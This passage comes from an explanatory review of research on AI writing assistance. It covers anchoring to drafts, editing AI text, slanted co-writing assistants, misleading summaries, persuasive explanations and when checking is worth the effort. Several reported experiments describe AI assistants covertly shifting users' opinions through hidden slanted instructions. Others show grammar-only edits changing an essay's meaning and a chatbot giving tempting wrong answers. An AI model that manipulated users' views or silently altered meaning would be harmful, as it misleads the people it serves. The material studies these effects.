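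The two accounts also make different predictions when a person has little to remember. If the billing migration is all Paul can recall of Ruth's year, a draft that calls her "solid" and one that calls her "excellent" will both remind him of the migration. Under selective recall, his verdicts after the two drafts should then differ little, whereas under insufficient adjustment there should still be a gap between them. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* draws a similar contrast for numerical estimates and, as its title indicates, supports selective recall.

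Epley and Gilovich (2004), in *Are adjustments insufficient?*, concluded that people adjust from anchors they generate themselves and know to be wrong, but not from uncertain anchors that come from outside. On that view, selective recall (selective accessibility) would explain the effect of AI drafts better than adjustment. Simmons et al. (2010) disagreed, finding that people do adjust from anchors that others provide, but that the adjustment is hard to detect when people are unsure which direction to adjust. They regard adjustment and selective accessibility as complementary, as does *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring*. However, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction from an anchor, and some psychologists consider selective accessibility refuted as well.

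A draft is harder to improve when the editor doesn't know which way it is wrong. Paul knew which way to correct "June", but he may not have known whether "solid" was too cool or too generous, in which case he had no obvious way to improve it.

### What a draft adds to anchoring

Editing usually takes less effort than composing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), participants edited some AI drafts and wrote other texts alone. They rated writing alone as more effortful, mentally demanding and time-consuming, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Even this small difference can affect when a person stops editing. Each further edit takes some effort, and once the obvious faults are gone, the next improvement may not seem worth it.

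Existing wording also acts as a default, because it stays unless someone changes it. *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which users tended to keep what a system provided rather than make the effort to change it. That research was about settings and ways of using a system, so applying it to sentences is an inference, but a plausible one for a sentence such as "kept the finance team informed throughout", on which Paul has no opinion.

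Default effects and insufficient adjustment should lead to different edits. If defaults are the main cause, people will leave many sentences untouched and remove others completely. If people adjust too little, they will change many sentences but keep them too close to the original. We can't tell these patterns apart from the average edit distance, but we might by comparing the draft and final text sentence by sentence.

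Finally, a draft's structure may limit which alternatives come to mind. A sentence about one project may lead Paul to think of Ruth's other projects but not her training work. The closest mechanism that has been tested is selective accessibility, but most experiments on it used numbers, so the effect of a text's structure remains a hypothesis.

### Editing a draft to sound like oneself

Baumler and colleagues tested how much people can change an AI's draft when they try. They recruited 100 people online and analysed the results of 81. Participants each chose six kinds of personal writing from a list of eight, such as an apology letter, wedding vows or a eulogy. They wrote two of the texts alone. For each of the other four, they listed some details, OpenAI's o4-mini turned these into a draft of about 150 words, and they edited it to sound like themselves. They had to spend at least two minutes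 on each draft.

The researchers compared styles with LUAR, a program that represents each text as a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts by the same author. Editing made the drafts more like the participants' unassisted writing, by 0.55 standard deviations, and less like AI text, by 0.41. But the edited texts were still much closer to AI text than to the participants' unassisted writing, by 1.43 standard deviations.

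By the paper's estimates, in the tasks where participants cared most about style, editing raised the text's similarity to their own writing from about 0.51 to 0.56, where 1 would mean an identical style. Similarity to AI text fell from 0.73 to 0.69. The gap between the two therefore shrank from 0.22 to 0.13, or by roughly two fifths.

One participant edited a set of wedding vows by changing about 9 words in every 100. "My love" became "My soon to be husband", and "curiosity" became "love". The result was slightly less like the participant's own writing than the draft was, as measured by LUAR. Another participant changed an apology letter much more heavily, switching to British spelling and admitting to "a bit of a scene in the restaurant". These edits moved the letter clearly towards the participant's own style. But both edited versions kept the draft's main points in the same order.

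The AI style that remained was also similar across participants. Their edited texts resembled one another more than they resembled each participant's own unassisted writing. Participants added many contractions, but they removed only 23% of the drafts' 254 em dashes and seldom changed less well-known signs of AI writing, such as "exploring" and "guiding".

Participants did not seem to feel this difference. They rated their edited texts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. Their ratings of the edited texts correlated only weakly with LUAR's scores (0.24). Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may have missed the AI's traces, or that LUAR may count features people don't consider part of their style. Afterwards, 58 of the 81 participants said that for this kind of writing they would prefer to edit AI drafts in future, 20 to write alone, and 3 to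 use the drafts unedited.

The researchers excluded people who never edited any draft, so texts from a broader sample would probably have stayed even closer to the AI's. But they had only two unassisted texts from each person, written for different tasks from the edited ones. Someone's eulogy may not sound much like their thank-you letter, so the measure may have underestimated how personal the edited texts were. Participants also invented their details and never sent the letters.

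The study is about style, and its participants supplied the content themselves. Paul left the content to the assistant too, so his case involves decisions that the experiment did not test. The study also had no group that edited drafts written by other people, so it is hard to know whether people edit AI drafts more lightly than human ones.

### Editing AI and human drafts of the same research

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* compares edits to published abstracts with edits to abstracts from GPT-4o. The experiment also varied whether participants knew the source, which makes a two-by-two design. The 297 participants had a background in computer science, and each edited three abstracts. Three reviewers who did not know the source judged each edited abstract, and a majority decided whether to accept it. Participants earned a bonus if an abstract chosen at random from their three was accepted.

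| Draft written by | Did the author know the source? | Mean edit distance (characters) | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| A person | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

When authors did not know whether a draft came from AI or a human, they changed about 65 fewer characters in the AI drafts than in the human ones. Reviewers accepted the two groups at similar rates, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Authors also found the AI drafts more readable, rating them 73 out of 100 on average against 68 for the human drafts, and they edited less when they rated a draft as more readable. This suggests that they made fewer changes because they saw less to fix.

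Unlike the other authors, those with doctorates changed the AI drafts more than the human ones. The researchers suggest that experienced writers recognise the quirks of AI text, while less experienced writers mistake its fluency for quality. If so, less experienced authors edited the AI drafts less partly because they did not see what needed changing.

Authors also changed 62 fewer characters in the human drafts when they knew that a person had written them (p = 0.045). Draft quality cannot explain this difference, because both groups edited the same abstracts. The researchers suspect a social reason, such as reluctance to interfere with another person's writing. When authors knew that a draft came from AI, editing fell by a smaller amount and the acceptance rate was higher, but chance could explain either change.

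The similar acceptance rates do not prove that the AI drafts were as good as the human drafts, because the scoring put lightly edited human drafts at a disadvantage. Reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published original on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant equally good, and the researchers counted only scores above 50 as acceptance. If an author left a human draft unchanged, the submission was identical to the original, so a consistent reviewer would have scored it 50, which counted as a rejection.

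### Suggestions built from the reader's own highlights

People might edit an AI's text less when it reflects their own choices. Qin and colleagues tested a version of this with 46 people, who read two opposing newspaper articles and wrote an argumentative essay with suggestions from GPT-4.1. The AI used only the passages they had highlighted for 24 of them and the full articles for the other 22.

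The researchers defined reliance as the share of words in the finished essay that came unchanged from the AI. It averaged 0.92 in the highlight group and 0.71 in the other group. The highlight group made an average of 588 edits, compared with 1,847 in the other group, and accepted 49% of the passages the AI offered, compared with 31%. They also felt less ownership of their essays, rating it 3.7 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.8.

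The highlight group did not rate the AI's output as clearly closer to their own ideas, and they were no more satisfied with the writing. This weakens the case that suggestions built from a person's own highlights suited that person better. The group also highlighted 45% of the reading material, compared with 5% in the other group. Qin and colleagues conclude that highlighting had become a way to give the AI input, so the highlights may be a poor guide to what a reader found important.

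The sample is small, and reliance varied widely among people who received suggestions from the full articles, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Both groups used AI, so the study cannot show how either kind of assistance differs from writing alone. Because the researchers did not grade the essays, it is unclear whether the highlight group accepted weak text too readily or had less reason to change it.

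### Separating a good draft from an anchoring effect

Editors may change little because the draft is good or because they are anchored to it. To tell these apart, researchers need to give editors different drafts of equal quality, much as Tversky and Kahneman used a wheel of fortune to vary the starting number in their experiment.

They could adapt the experiment with opposite drafts by randomising only choices between equally good options. Suppose Ruth had two achievements that independent managers consider equally important, and a program decides at random which one the draft mentions first. If, say, 80% of editors keep whichever order they receive, the draft has influenced the order, and quality cannot be the reason. The same method works for two verdicts that the managers consider equally fair. It measures the combined effect of anchoring and defaults, but only when the options really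 are equal.

A second design could separate the mechanisms. One group edits a draft, a second reads the draft and then writes without it, and a third never sees it. The second group can't save effort by keeping the draft's sentences. If their texts still resemble the draft more than the third group's do, they must have carried something over from reading it. They may have recalled ideas selectively, or they may have rightly adopted a good idea. To distinguish these, the researchers would still have to randomise which of several equally good options the draft contains.

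Researchers can also measure quality directly. Participants could write one appraisal alone and another from a draft, and readers who don't know which is which could compare them. If readers prefer the edited version, staying close to the draft was probably a reasonable choice overall. But it could still have kept the writer from a better verdict. Paul's edited appraisal might be clearer than anything he would have written alone, yet call Ruth "solid" when he would otherwise have chosen "excellent".

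## Can a draft's wording or a summary change what the user thinks?

Paul may have kept the word "solid" because changing it was too much trouble, even though he thought Ruth had an excellent year. In that case, the draft changed her file but not his opinion. Drafts can change opinions too. In co-writing experiments, people who write with an assistant that favours one side of a question tend to report views closer to that side afterwards, and most don't notice the slant. A summary could also change a reader's mind by leaving out facts that would have led to a different conclusion. An experiment with law students found no such effect, but the students also had the full source.

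### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant running on GPT-3, an older LLM, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When a participant paused, the assistant suggested a continuation in grey letters, which they could accept word by word or ignore by typing on.

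When participants argued strongly for the opposite view, GPT-3 tended to produce text that agreed with them. To keep the assistant one-sided, the researchers had the software repeat the hidden instruction just before each participant's latest sentence. Judges classed 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested as supporting the intended side. An ordinary assistant would probably agree with its users more often.

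A separate group of 500 people classified the sentences in the finished posts. Participants who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Those with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These two multiples come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. If so, the share of favourable sentences with the favourable assistant was about 44%, not the 57% that multiplying 28% by 2.04 would give.

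Participants then answered survey questions, including whether social media is good for society. Of those who wrote alone, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The difference was 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant moved opinions the other way by 0.19. Both effects are small by the usual conventions. The posts had moved more than twice as far, by about 0.5 standard deviations, so some participants had probably written things they did not fully believe.

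Few participants simply let the assistant write for them. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and accepted 11.5% whole. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistant's influence on posts was 0.38 for people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes. Participants set their own pace, and accepting suggestions is a quick way to finish, so this difference may not mean that haste makes people easier to influence.

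Most participants called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant noticed that it was one-sided, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. The researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to it. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups sound, but without those earlier opinions the study cannot show how much any one person's view changed.

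### Later experiments, and whether warnings help

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 participants in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in education. Some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. Others read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without the assistant. On a five-point scale, people who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who had no help.

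The list had a weaker effect than the assistant, so new arguments are unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, unlike a list, a suggestion also arrives just when a writer is looking for something to say.

Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. This group was self-selected, so its members may have differed from the rest to begin with. But people who reject arguments for testing probably like it least, which would tend to hide a shift in its favour.

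For the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks in advance. The participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with or without slanted suggestions from GPT-4. Those who saw the suggestions moved towards the AI's side, while the control group did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Dolan reports that neither measure reduced the shift. This surprised Williams-Ceci, since similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. One possible reason is that people who are warned learn that the suggestions lean one way, but not what they would have thought without them.

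This replication used new topics and newer models, but it was not independent, because four of the paper's six authors also worked on the 2023 experiment. All three experiments used deliberately slanted assistants, so they are good evidence of what a biased assistant can do and weaker evidence about the assistants most people use. They also measured opinions soon after the writing, so in Guingrich and colleagues' terms, they support the uptake of a belief but do not show that it lasts.

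Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* suggests that autocomplete's influence on a writer's views may matter little in a mundane email. The greater concern is that even small shifts in individual views could move public opinion in one direction, because many people use the same model.

Williams-Ceci names several possible causes, but the experiments could not distinguish between them. Paul might adjust his opinion of Ruth to fit the appraisal he has filed, which psychologists call reducing cognitive dissonance. He might infer his opinion from having signed the appraisal, as self-perception theory would predict. Or writing about Ruth's silence in meetings might make those meetings easier to recall, an effect similar to the selective accessibility used to explain anchoring.

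For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with a slanted AI assistant, then interviewed each of them while replaying the session on screen. Reading and judging suggestions took up much of the time participants would otherwise have spent thinking of ideas. They often began evaluating a suggestion before they had worked out their own view, and then developed the idea it contained. They still felt in full control because they could have changed anything.

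The same researchers analysed 1,291 writing sessions. Topics the assistant suggested were much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers allowed for text that writers had accepted directly. Some of this link may run the other way, since the assistant continued what people had already typed and may have suggested topics they were about to raise. But the interviews make it plausible that suggestions change the question a writer is answering. Paul might start by asking what to say about Ruth and end up asking only whether she could speak more in meetings.

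### When a grammar edit changes the claim

Asking an AI only to correct a finished text seems safer, because the writer has already made the judgement calls. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with the 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021. Each student had written a draft and revised it after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three LLMs from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with instructions ranging from revising the essay generally to correcting only its grammar. They could then compare each AI revision with the student's own.

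To measure changes in meaning, the researchers used an embedding model. Like LUAR, it turns each text into a list of numbers, but it matches texts by content instead of author. They reduced each list to a point on a two-dimensional map and drew an arrow from the first draft to the revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. The LLMs' arrows were longer and mostly pointed the same way, towards a part of the map with no human essays. The shifts were largest when the LLMs completed or expanded an essay. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the LLMs shifted essays substantially, and by more than the students did, although the students had been free to change their arguments.

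An embedding also reflects vocabulary and style, so a long arrow does not prove that the claim changed. The LLMs changed the style even when they were supposed to make minimal edits, using 31–56% fewer pronouns and 40–87% more adjectives. Individual examples, such as the grammar edit that reversed the reason for the student's conclusion, are more direct evidence that the meaning changed.

The expert comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so an LLM that was given them and told to fix only the grammar had conflicting guidance. This conflict probably isn't the main cause of the LLMs' shared drift, because the paper reports that the comments reduced it.

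The researchers' analysis of peer reviews shows how emphasis can change in professional work. They compared reviews of about 9,000 papers, each with one review classed as human-written and one classed as AI-written, so differences in the quality of the papers cannot explain the results. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones, a difference of 0.3 points, although the paper's abstract gives it as a full point. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while the AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work. An LLM sorted the comments into these categories, which adds some uncertainty.

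A conference official who relies on those reviews to decide about a paper is much like someone reading a summary. If a review leaves out that the paper is unclear, the official may never find out.

### What a summary leaves out

A summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose that Paul's director asks an AI to summarise colleagues' comments about Ruth:

| Distortion | In the comments | In the summary |
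|---|---|---|
| Omission | Ruth finished the billing migration and trained two new colleagues. | Ruth finished the billing migration. |
| Overgeneralisation | Two of the nine people in finance said that updates came late. | Finance said that updates came late. |
| Changed framing | The migration finished a month late because the supplier missed its deadline. | Ruth's migration overran by a month. |

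The director could check both statements about the migration and find them true. But she could see what is wrong only by going back to the source, as with the omission in Paul's draft.

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) measured how summaries affect readers' decisions. In early 2022, they had 206 students from nine American law schools each read three legal complaints, the documents in which a plaintiff sets out a case. The students answered factual questions about each complaint and rated whether the plaintiff should win. Some had a one-sentence AI summary beside the complaint, some had AI highlighting on the complaint, some had both, and the rest had neither. The highlighting marked the words that had most influenced the AI's summary.

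| Help from the AI | Effect on time | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting only | About 16 minutes, against 22 without AI (29.7% less) | No detectable difference |
| Summary only | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Both | Faster than no AI, but slower than highlighting only | No detectable difference |

Average accuracy ranged from 85.4% with both kinds of help to 87.7% with the summary alone. The researchers' test could rule out only differences of roughly seven percentage points (about half a standard deviation) or more, so a smaller loss or gain is still possible.

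The ratings of the plaintiffs' cases are more relevant to judgement. Neither the summaries nor the highlighting measurably changed them. One summary began "Defendant discriminated against Plaintiff on the basis of his race", which presents the plaintiff's allegation as fact. That wording might be expected to make readers favour the plaintiff, but law students presumably know that a complaint gives only one side, and they had the whole document in front of them.

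Readers needed the full text because the questions asked for details, such as the state in which a company had an address, that a one-sentence summary could not contain. This probably explains why the summaries saved no time. Highlighting could direct readers to useful passages while leaving the rest of the text visible.

The conditions were favourable in other ways. Two lawyers, working independently, both judged 58 of 100 sampled summaries fit to publish, and the researchers used only summaries from that group. The students had no time limit, and each received $20 however well they did. We can therefore infer little from the result about a hurried director who reads only the summary. To test that case, researchers could give readers summaries that differ in a single omission, give another group the full source, and compare the decisions.

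### Persuasive explanations

The co-writing experiments randomly assigned people to groups with or without slanted suggestions, so they provide causal evidence that such suggestions change opinions. There is less evidence that persuasive wording makes people follow an AI when it is wrong.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the others also read an explanation in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The AI was right in roughly 67–76% of cases, depending on the task and wording.

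People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none (p = 0.03). The evidence for an increase was weaker with a somewhat persuasive explanation, and reliance declined with an extremely persuasive one. The experiment shows that adding an explanation can increase reliance, but not that more persuasive language increases it further.

The explanations did not improve accuracy. To find out why, the researchers ran an analysis they had not planned and found that much of the extra reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong. This finding needs confirmation in a new experiment. Suppose an AI makes 100 predictions and 70 are right (the following rates are invented). Without explanations, people follow 80% of the right predictions and 50% of the wrong ones. They get 56 answers right by following the AI and 15 by overriding it, for a total of 71. With explanations,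 they follow 83% of the right predictions and 57% of the wrong ones. They gain about two correct answers and lose about two, so they rely on the AI more but still get 71 right.

### Confident tone, agreement and unflagged choices

An AI can also make a writer sound surer than they are. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. An LLM then wrote its own version of each paragraph from the person's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full text. Participants could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and most changes were minor.

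More than 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing which came from an AI. The AI versions made writers seem 7.8 points out of 100 more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. Writers who had seemed unsure in their own paragraphs gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who had already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. Chance variation in the ratings would produce some of that pattern, because unusually low ratings tend to be followed by higher ones.

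Most participants did not want an AI to make their opinions seem more extreme. Yet they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about such changes did not reliably affect how often people edited or preferred the AI's text.

These results show that AI assistance changes how certain a writer sounds to others, but not that the writer becomes more certain. The AI's paragraphs were also clearer and much more informative, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of a confident tone. In further tests, AI text persuaded readers more when it distorted the writer's position more, but here too several features of the text may have changed together.

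People may find it harder to notice a slant they agree with. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people accepted more suggestions from an assistant that shared their view, and they were less likely to notice that it was one-sided. Because the researchers assigned the assistants at random, this is stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation. But they had to ask people about their original views after the task, and using the assistant had already affected those answers. If Paul thinks Ruth is too quiet, he may accept the criticism of her without considering whether the assistant had good grounds for it.

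The effect of leaving judgement calls unflagged is harder to assess, because none of these experiments compared a draft that flagged them with an otherwise identical draft that did not. The warnings that failed were general. They told people that an assistant was biased or that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. A note beside "solid" saying that Ruth's emails would also support "strong" would have given Paul a specific choice to make.

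## Why do people check less once a draft exists?

If Paul had written Ruth's appraisal himself, he would have needed some basis for saying that she kept the finance team informed. He might have searched his emails or asked someone in finance, or he would have left the subject out. The draft already contained the claim, so checking it became a separate job, and he skipped it. Whether that was careless or a sensible use of his ten minutes depends on how long a check takes and how much trouble it is likely to prevent.

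### When a check is worth the time

A check pays when:

> p × d × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that the text contains an error, *d* is the chance that the check finds it, *L* is the loss if the error goes through, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the claim about the finance team is false. If it is false, asking a colleague on that team would reveal this 60% of the time, and leaving it in Ruth's file would eventually do £200 of damage. The check is then worth 0.05 × 0.6 × £200 = £6. If it takes five minutes, Paul should do it if his time is worth £1 a minute, because it costs £5, but not if his time is worth £2 a minute, because it then costs £10.

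| Situation | Value of the check | Cost | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary afternoon | £6.00 | £5 | Yes |
| A deadline makes each minute worth £2 | £6.00 | £10 | No |
| The AI is wrong 1% of the time, not 5% | £1.20 | £5 | No |
| Paul counts only the £50 of the loss that falls on him | £1.50 | £5 | Not to Paul |

A deadline makes the five-minute check harder to fit in because Paul has to take the time from something else. He could check for two minutes instead, but he would probably find fewer errors.

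Skipping the check is rational under the deadline. It is also rational with the more accurate AI, where Paul would spend £5 to save £1.20. He will sometimes let an error through, but checking would cost him more. If he skips the check because most of the loss falls on Ruth and the firm, his choice is rational only for him, since the check is still worth £6 to everyone together.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict of interest mathematically. In its main example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, so the worker has less reason to check than the institution would like. A worker who reasons correctly can therefore check so little that the institution is worse off than before it had AI. In this model, a small difference in the ability to spot errors can determine whether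 a worker checks the AI's output or sends it unread. These results are about idealised workers, but they show that checking can fall without any psychological bias.

The time a check takes also depends on what Paul is checking. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which discusses AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool can be worth using even if people review everything, provided that reviewing takes much less effort than producing. This holds for copying details out of forms, but not for work that is mostly judgement, where checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. Paul can check a date in seconds. To check "solid", he would have to think through Ruth's whole year, and he might still not be sure. If he considers only time, he therefore has the least reason to check the judgement calls in a draft.

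### The price of trusting an AI too much

People can choose how long to check, as well as whether to check at all. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to reveal an error than the one before. In its example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, but 600 to deal with later if nobody finds it. Catching an error therefore saves 590 minutes, and if a draft contains one, the first minute of checking has roughly a one in five chance of finding it. That minute saves time on average only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error, since at that rate the expected saving is 0.0085 × 590 / 5, or about one minute.

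By Lijo's formula, a worker should check for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain an error, and for less than one minute if 1% do. In both cases about 0.85% of finished texts will still contain an error, because the worker stops when another minute of checking is no longer worth the time. A more accurate AI therefore saves time, but it doesn't improve the finished work until it is so accurate that checking isn't worthwhile at all. The exact result depends on how quickly checks find errors, which Lijo assumes rather than measures.

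All this requires the worker to know how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it is wrong 10% of the time but the worker believes the rate is 1%. The worker will finish each task about 12 minutes sooner, but the errors that get through will do enough damage to make the total loss about 33 minutes per task. A worker who is ten times too suspicious loses only about seven minutes. A manager who only timed the work would see the 12 minutes saved and could easily mistake excessive trust for efficiency.

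It is also hard to show that an AI is accurate enough to leave unchecked. With these numbers, a worker would need to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, and Paul writes only a handful of appraisals a year.

Lijo cites a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people did weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. His own experiment used AI reviewers, so it is not evidence about people. We can use the formula to work out when a check is worth doing, but not whether someone who skipped one had weighed the effort against the stakes or had simply found the answer convincing.

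### Puzzles with tempting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave tested how readily people accept an AI's answer when they are free to ignore it. All three experiments use seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each has a wrong answer that comes to mind immediately and a right answer that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20.

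Participants with access to AI see a GPT-4o chatbot in the same window as each puzzle. They can ask it anything or ignore it, and they type their own final answer. Hidden instructions make the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. Study 2 adds a time limit, and Study 3 adds payment for correct answers and immediate feedback.

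Study 1 had 359 participants in a university laboratory. The researchers randomly gave 238 of them access to the chatbot, and the other 121 worked alone.

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People with access to the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also 11.7 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, than people who worked alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall detectably when they happened to get more wrong answers.

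The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot caused mistakes. Its faulty answer was the same one that intuition suggests, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed it would have made a mistake anyway. The faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but people consulted it on only 52.8% of them. If it had no effect when they didn't consult it, it lowered accuracy by roughly 27 points when they did. So for every 100 times people consulted the chatbot and received a faulty answer, they followed it about 80 times but lost a correct answer they would otherwise have given only about 27 times. Only those 27 or so cases meet the definition of overreliance, which requires that the person could have done better.

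The puzzles' wrong answers are unusually easy to accept because they are designed to tempt people. A false statement in an AI draft might also look plausible, but it won't always match what the reader already thinks. However, errors in the puzzles should be easier to catch than errors in a draft. Once someone thinks of adding up the prices of the bat and the ball, the check takes a few seconds, whereas Paul would have to contact the finance team.

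Participants may also have had little reason to check. The paper describes no reward for correct answers in Study 1, so a mistake had almost no consequences for them. They also had little reason to expect a chatbot that was wrong half the time. If they assumed it was nearly always right, skipping the check was reasonable, even though the assumption was false. People who said they trusted AI more followed the faulty answers more often, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less. These are correlations, so they don't show that lowering someone's trust would make that person check more.

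### Reports that students submitted unedited

Unlike the puzzles, which required a single answer, the task in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) had people work from AI-written reports. Seventy-one students on one university course tested an AI shopping assistant by trying to make it give harmful, false or otherwise faulty advice. They spent 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it, and about half started with the assisted part. In that part, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested questions to ask, flagged possible failures in the replies and drafted a report for the student to review.

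The researchers designed the system so that the student would make the final judgement, but the students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word. The median report was 52 words long in the part of the study with AI and 16 words long in the part without it. One student recalled that with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it."

The students mostly kept the AI's labels as well. Of the 275 replies the AI flagged, they put 96% in the same category of failure and gave 81% the same severity, although some complained that it flagged harmless replies. But in their own final judgement, only 51 of the 310 questions they asked in the assisted part had produced a failure. The paper does not explain the gap between 275 and 51, but students may have kept the AI's label on some replies while disagreeing that they were real problems.

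An unedited report may still be good. Park and colleagues had no independent experts judge the replies and planted no errors, so it is unclear how many of the 150 reports needed changes. The students also had good reason not to spend long on a draft, because they had 12 minutes to find as many failures as possible and editing took time away from the search. Nothing in the paper suggests that they would have faced consequences for a poor report.

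The same students were much more willing to do without the AI's suggested questions. They wrote 132 of the 310 questions themselves, and 21 students used none of the suggestions. The researchers distinguish between help that gives people something to reason with and help that does part of the reasoning for them. On this account, a student given a suggested question still has to decide what to try, while a student given a finished report only has to accept or correct it. This is plausible, but students may also have put more of their own work into the questions because those were the main point of the exercise and the report was paperwork. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some students a complete report and others only a list of findings to write up.

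### Polish and the "early draft" label

In a study published on its own website, Atlassian, which sells software for workplace teams, tested whether polished text makes faults harder to find. It randomly assigned 903 office workers to review one of three versions of a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The first version was rough. In the second, AI had tidied the grammar and formatting and replaced plain words with business language. The third was polished in the same way but carried the label "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback.

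Every version of the proposal, which was for a self-help website, had two planted errors. It included no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by visits when the aim was to reduce requests for help. Compared with reviewers of the rough version, those who read the unlabelled polished version were 22% less likely to notice the missing plan and 15% less likely to notice the wrong measure. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback.

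Yet reviewers of the polished version spent 62% more time on the review, so they did not miss the errors by rushing. Polish seems to have made checking both slower and less likely to succeed. Reviewers may have spent the extra time working through heavier language, which left them less attention for the plan itself. They were also 2.5 times as likely to consider the proposal highly finalised, which may have led them to look for small corrections instead of asking whether the plan made sense. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

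Polished writing used to be reasonable evidence of care, because someone had to spend time on it. An AI can now produce it from rough notes in seconds, so a reader who assumes a polished draft has been checked will underestimate the chance of an error.

The label reduced the share of readers who saw the proposal as highly finalised from 37% to 21%, and readers were as willing to criticise it as they were the rough version. Atlassian concludes that the label almost entirely removes the effect of polish. However, its published account omits the most important result, which is how many reviewers of the labelled version found the two errors. The label also came with a request for feedback, and reviewers may have responded to the request.

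Atlassian also leaves out the margin of error and the underlying rates, so a 22% relative fall could mean a drop from 50% of reviewers to 39%, or from 10% to about 8%. It reports that managers and people over 45 noticed the errors about equally often whether or not the proposal was polished, while younger and entry-level staff noticed them much less often when it was polished. Experience may well protect people, but comparisons between smaller groups are less certain than the overall result. The study used only one proposal, and no group read a version polished by a human editor, so the effect may have little to do with AI itself.

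### What programmers say about checking in a hurry

Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026), in *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, interviewed four people from different teams at a hackathon, an event where teams build software at great speed. It lasted 28 hours in September 2025, and the judges gave credit for skilful use of AI. Interviews can show what people believe got in the way of checking, but not that a deadline reduced it, because nobody knows how the same people would have worked with more time.

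None of the teams had rules about checking AI output, but all four people said they wanted to check or adjust it before using it. One described going through generated code line by line and comparing the answers of two AI systems. Another said his team always edited what the AI produced, partly because one system had repeatedly made things up.

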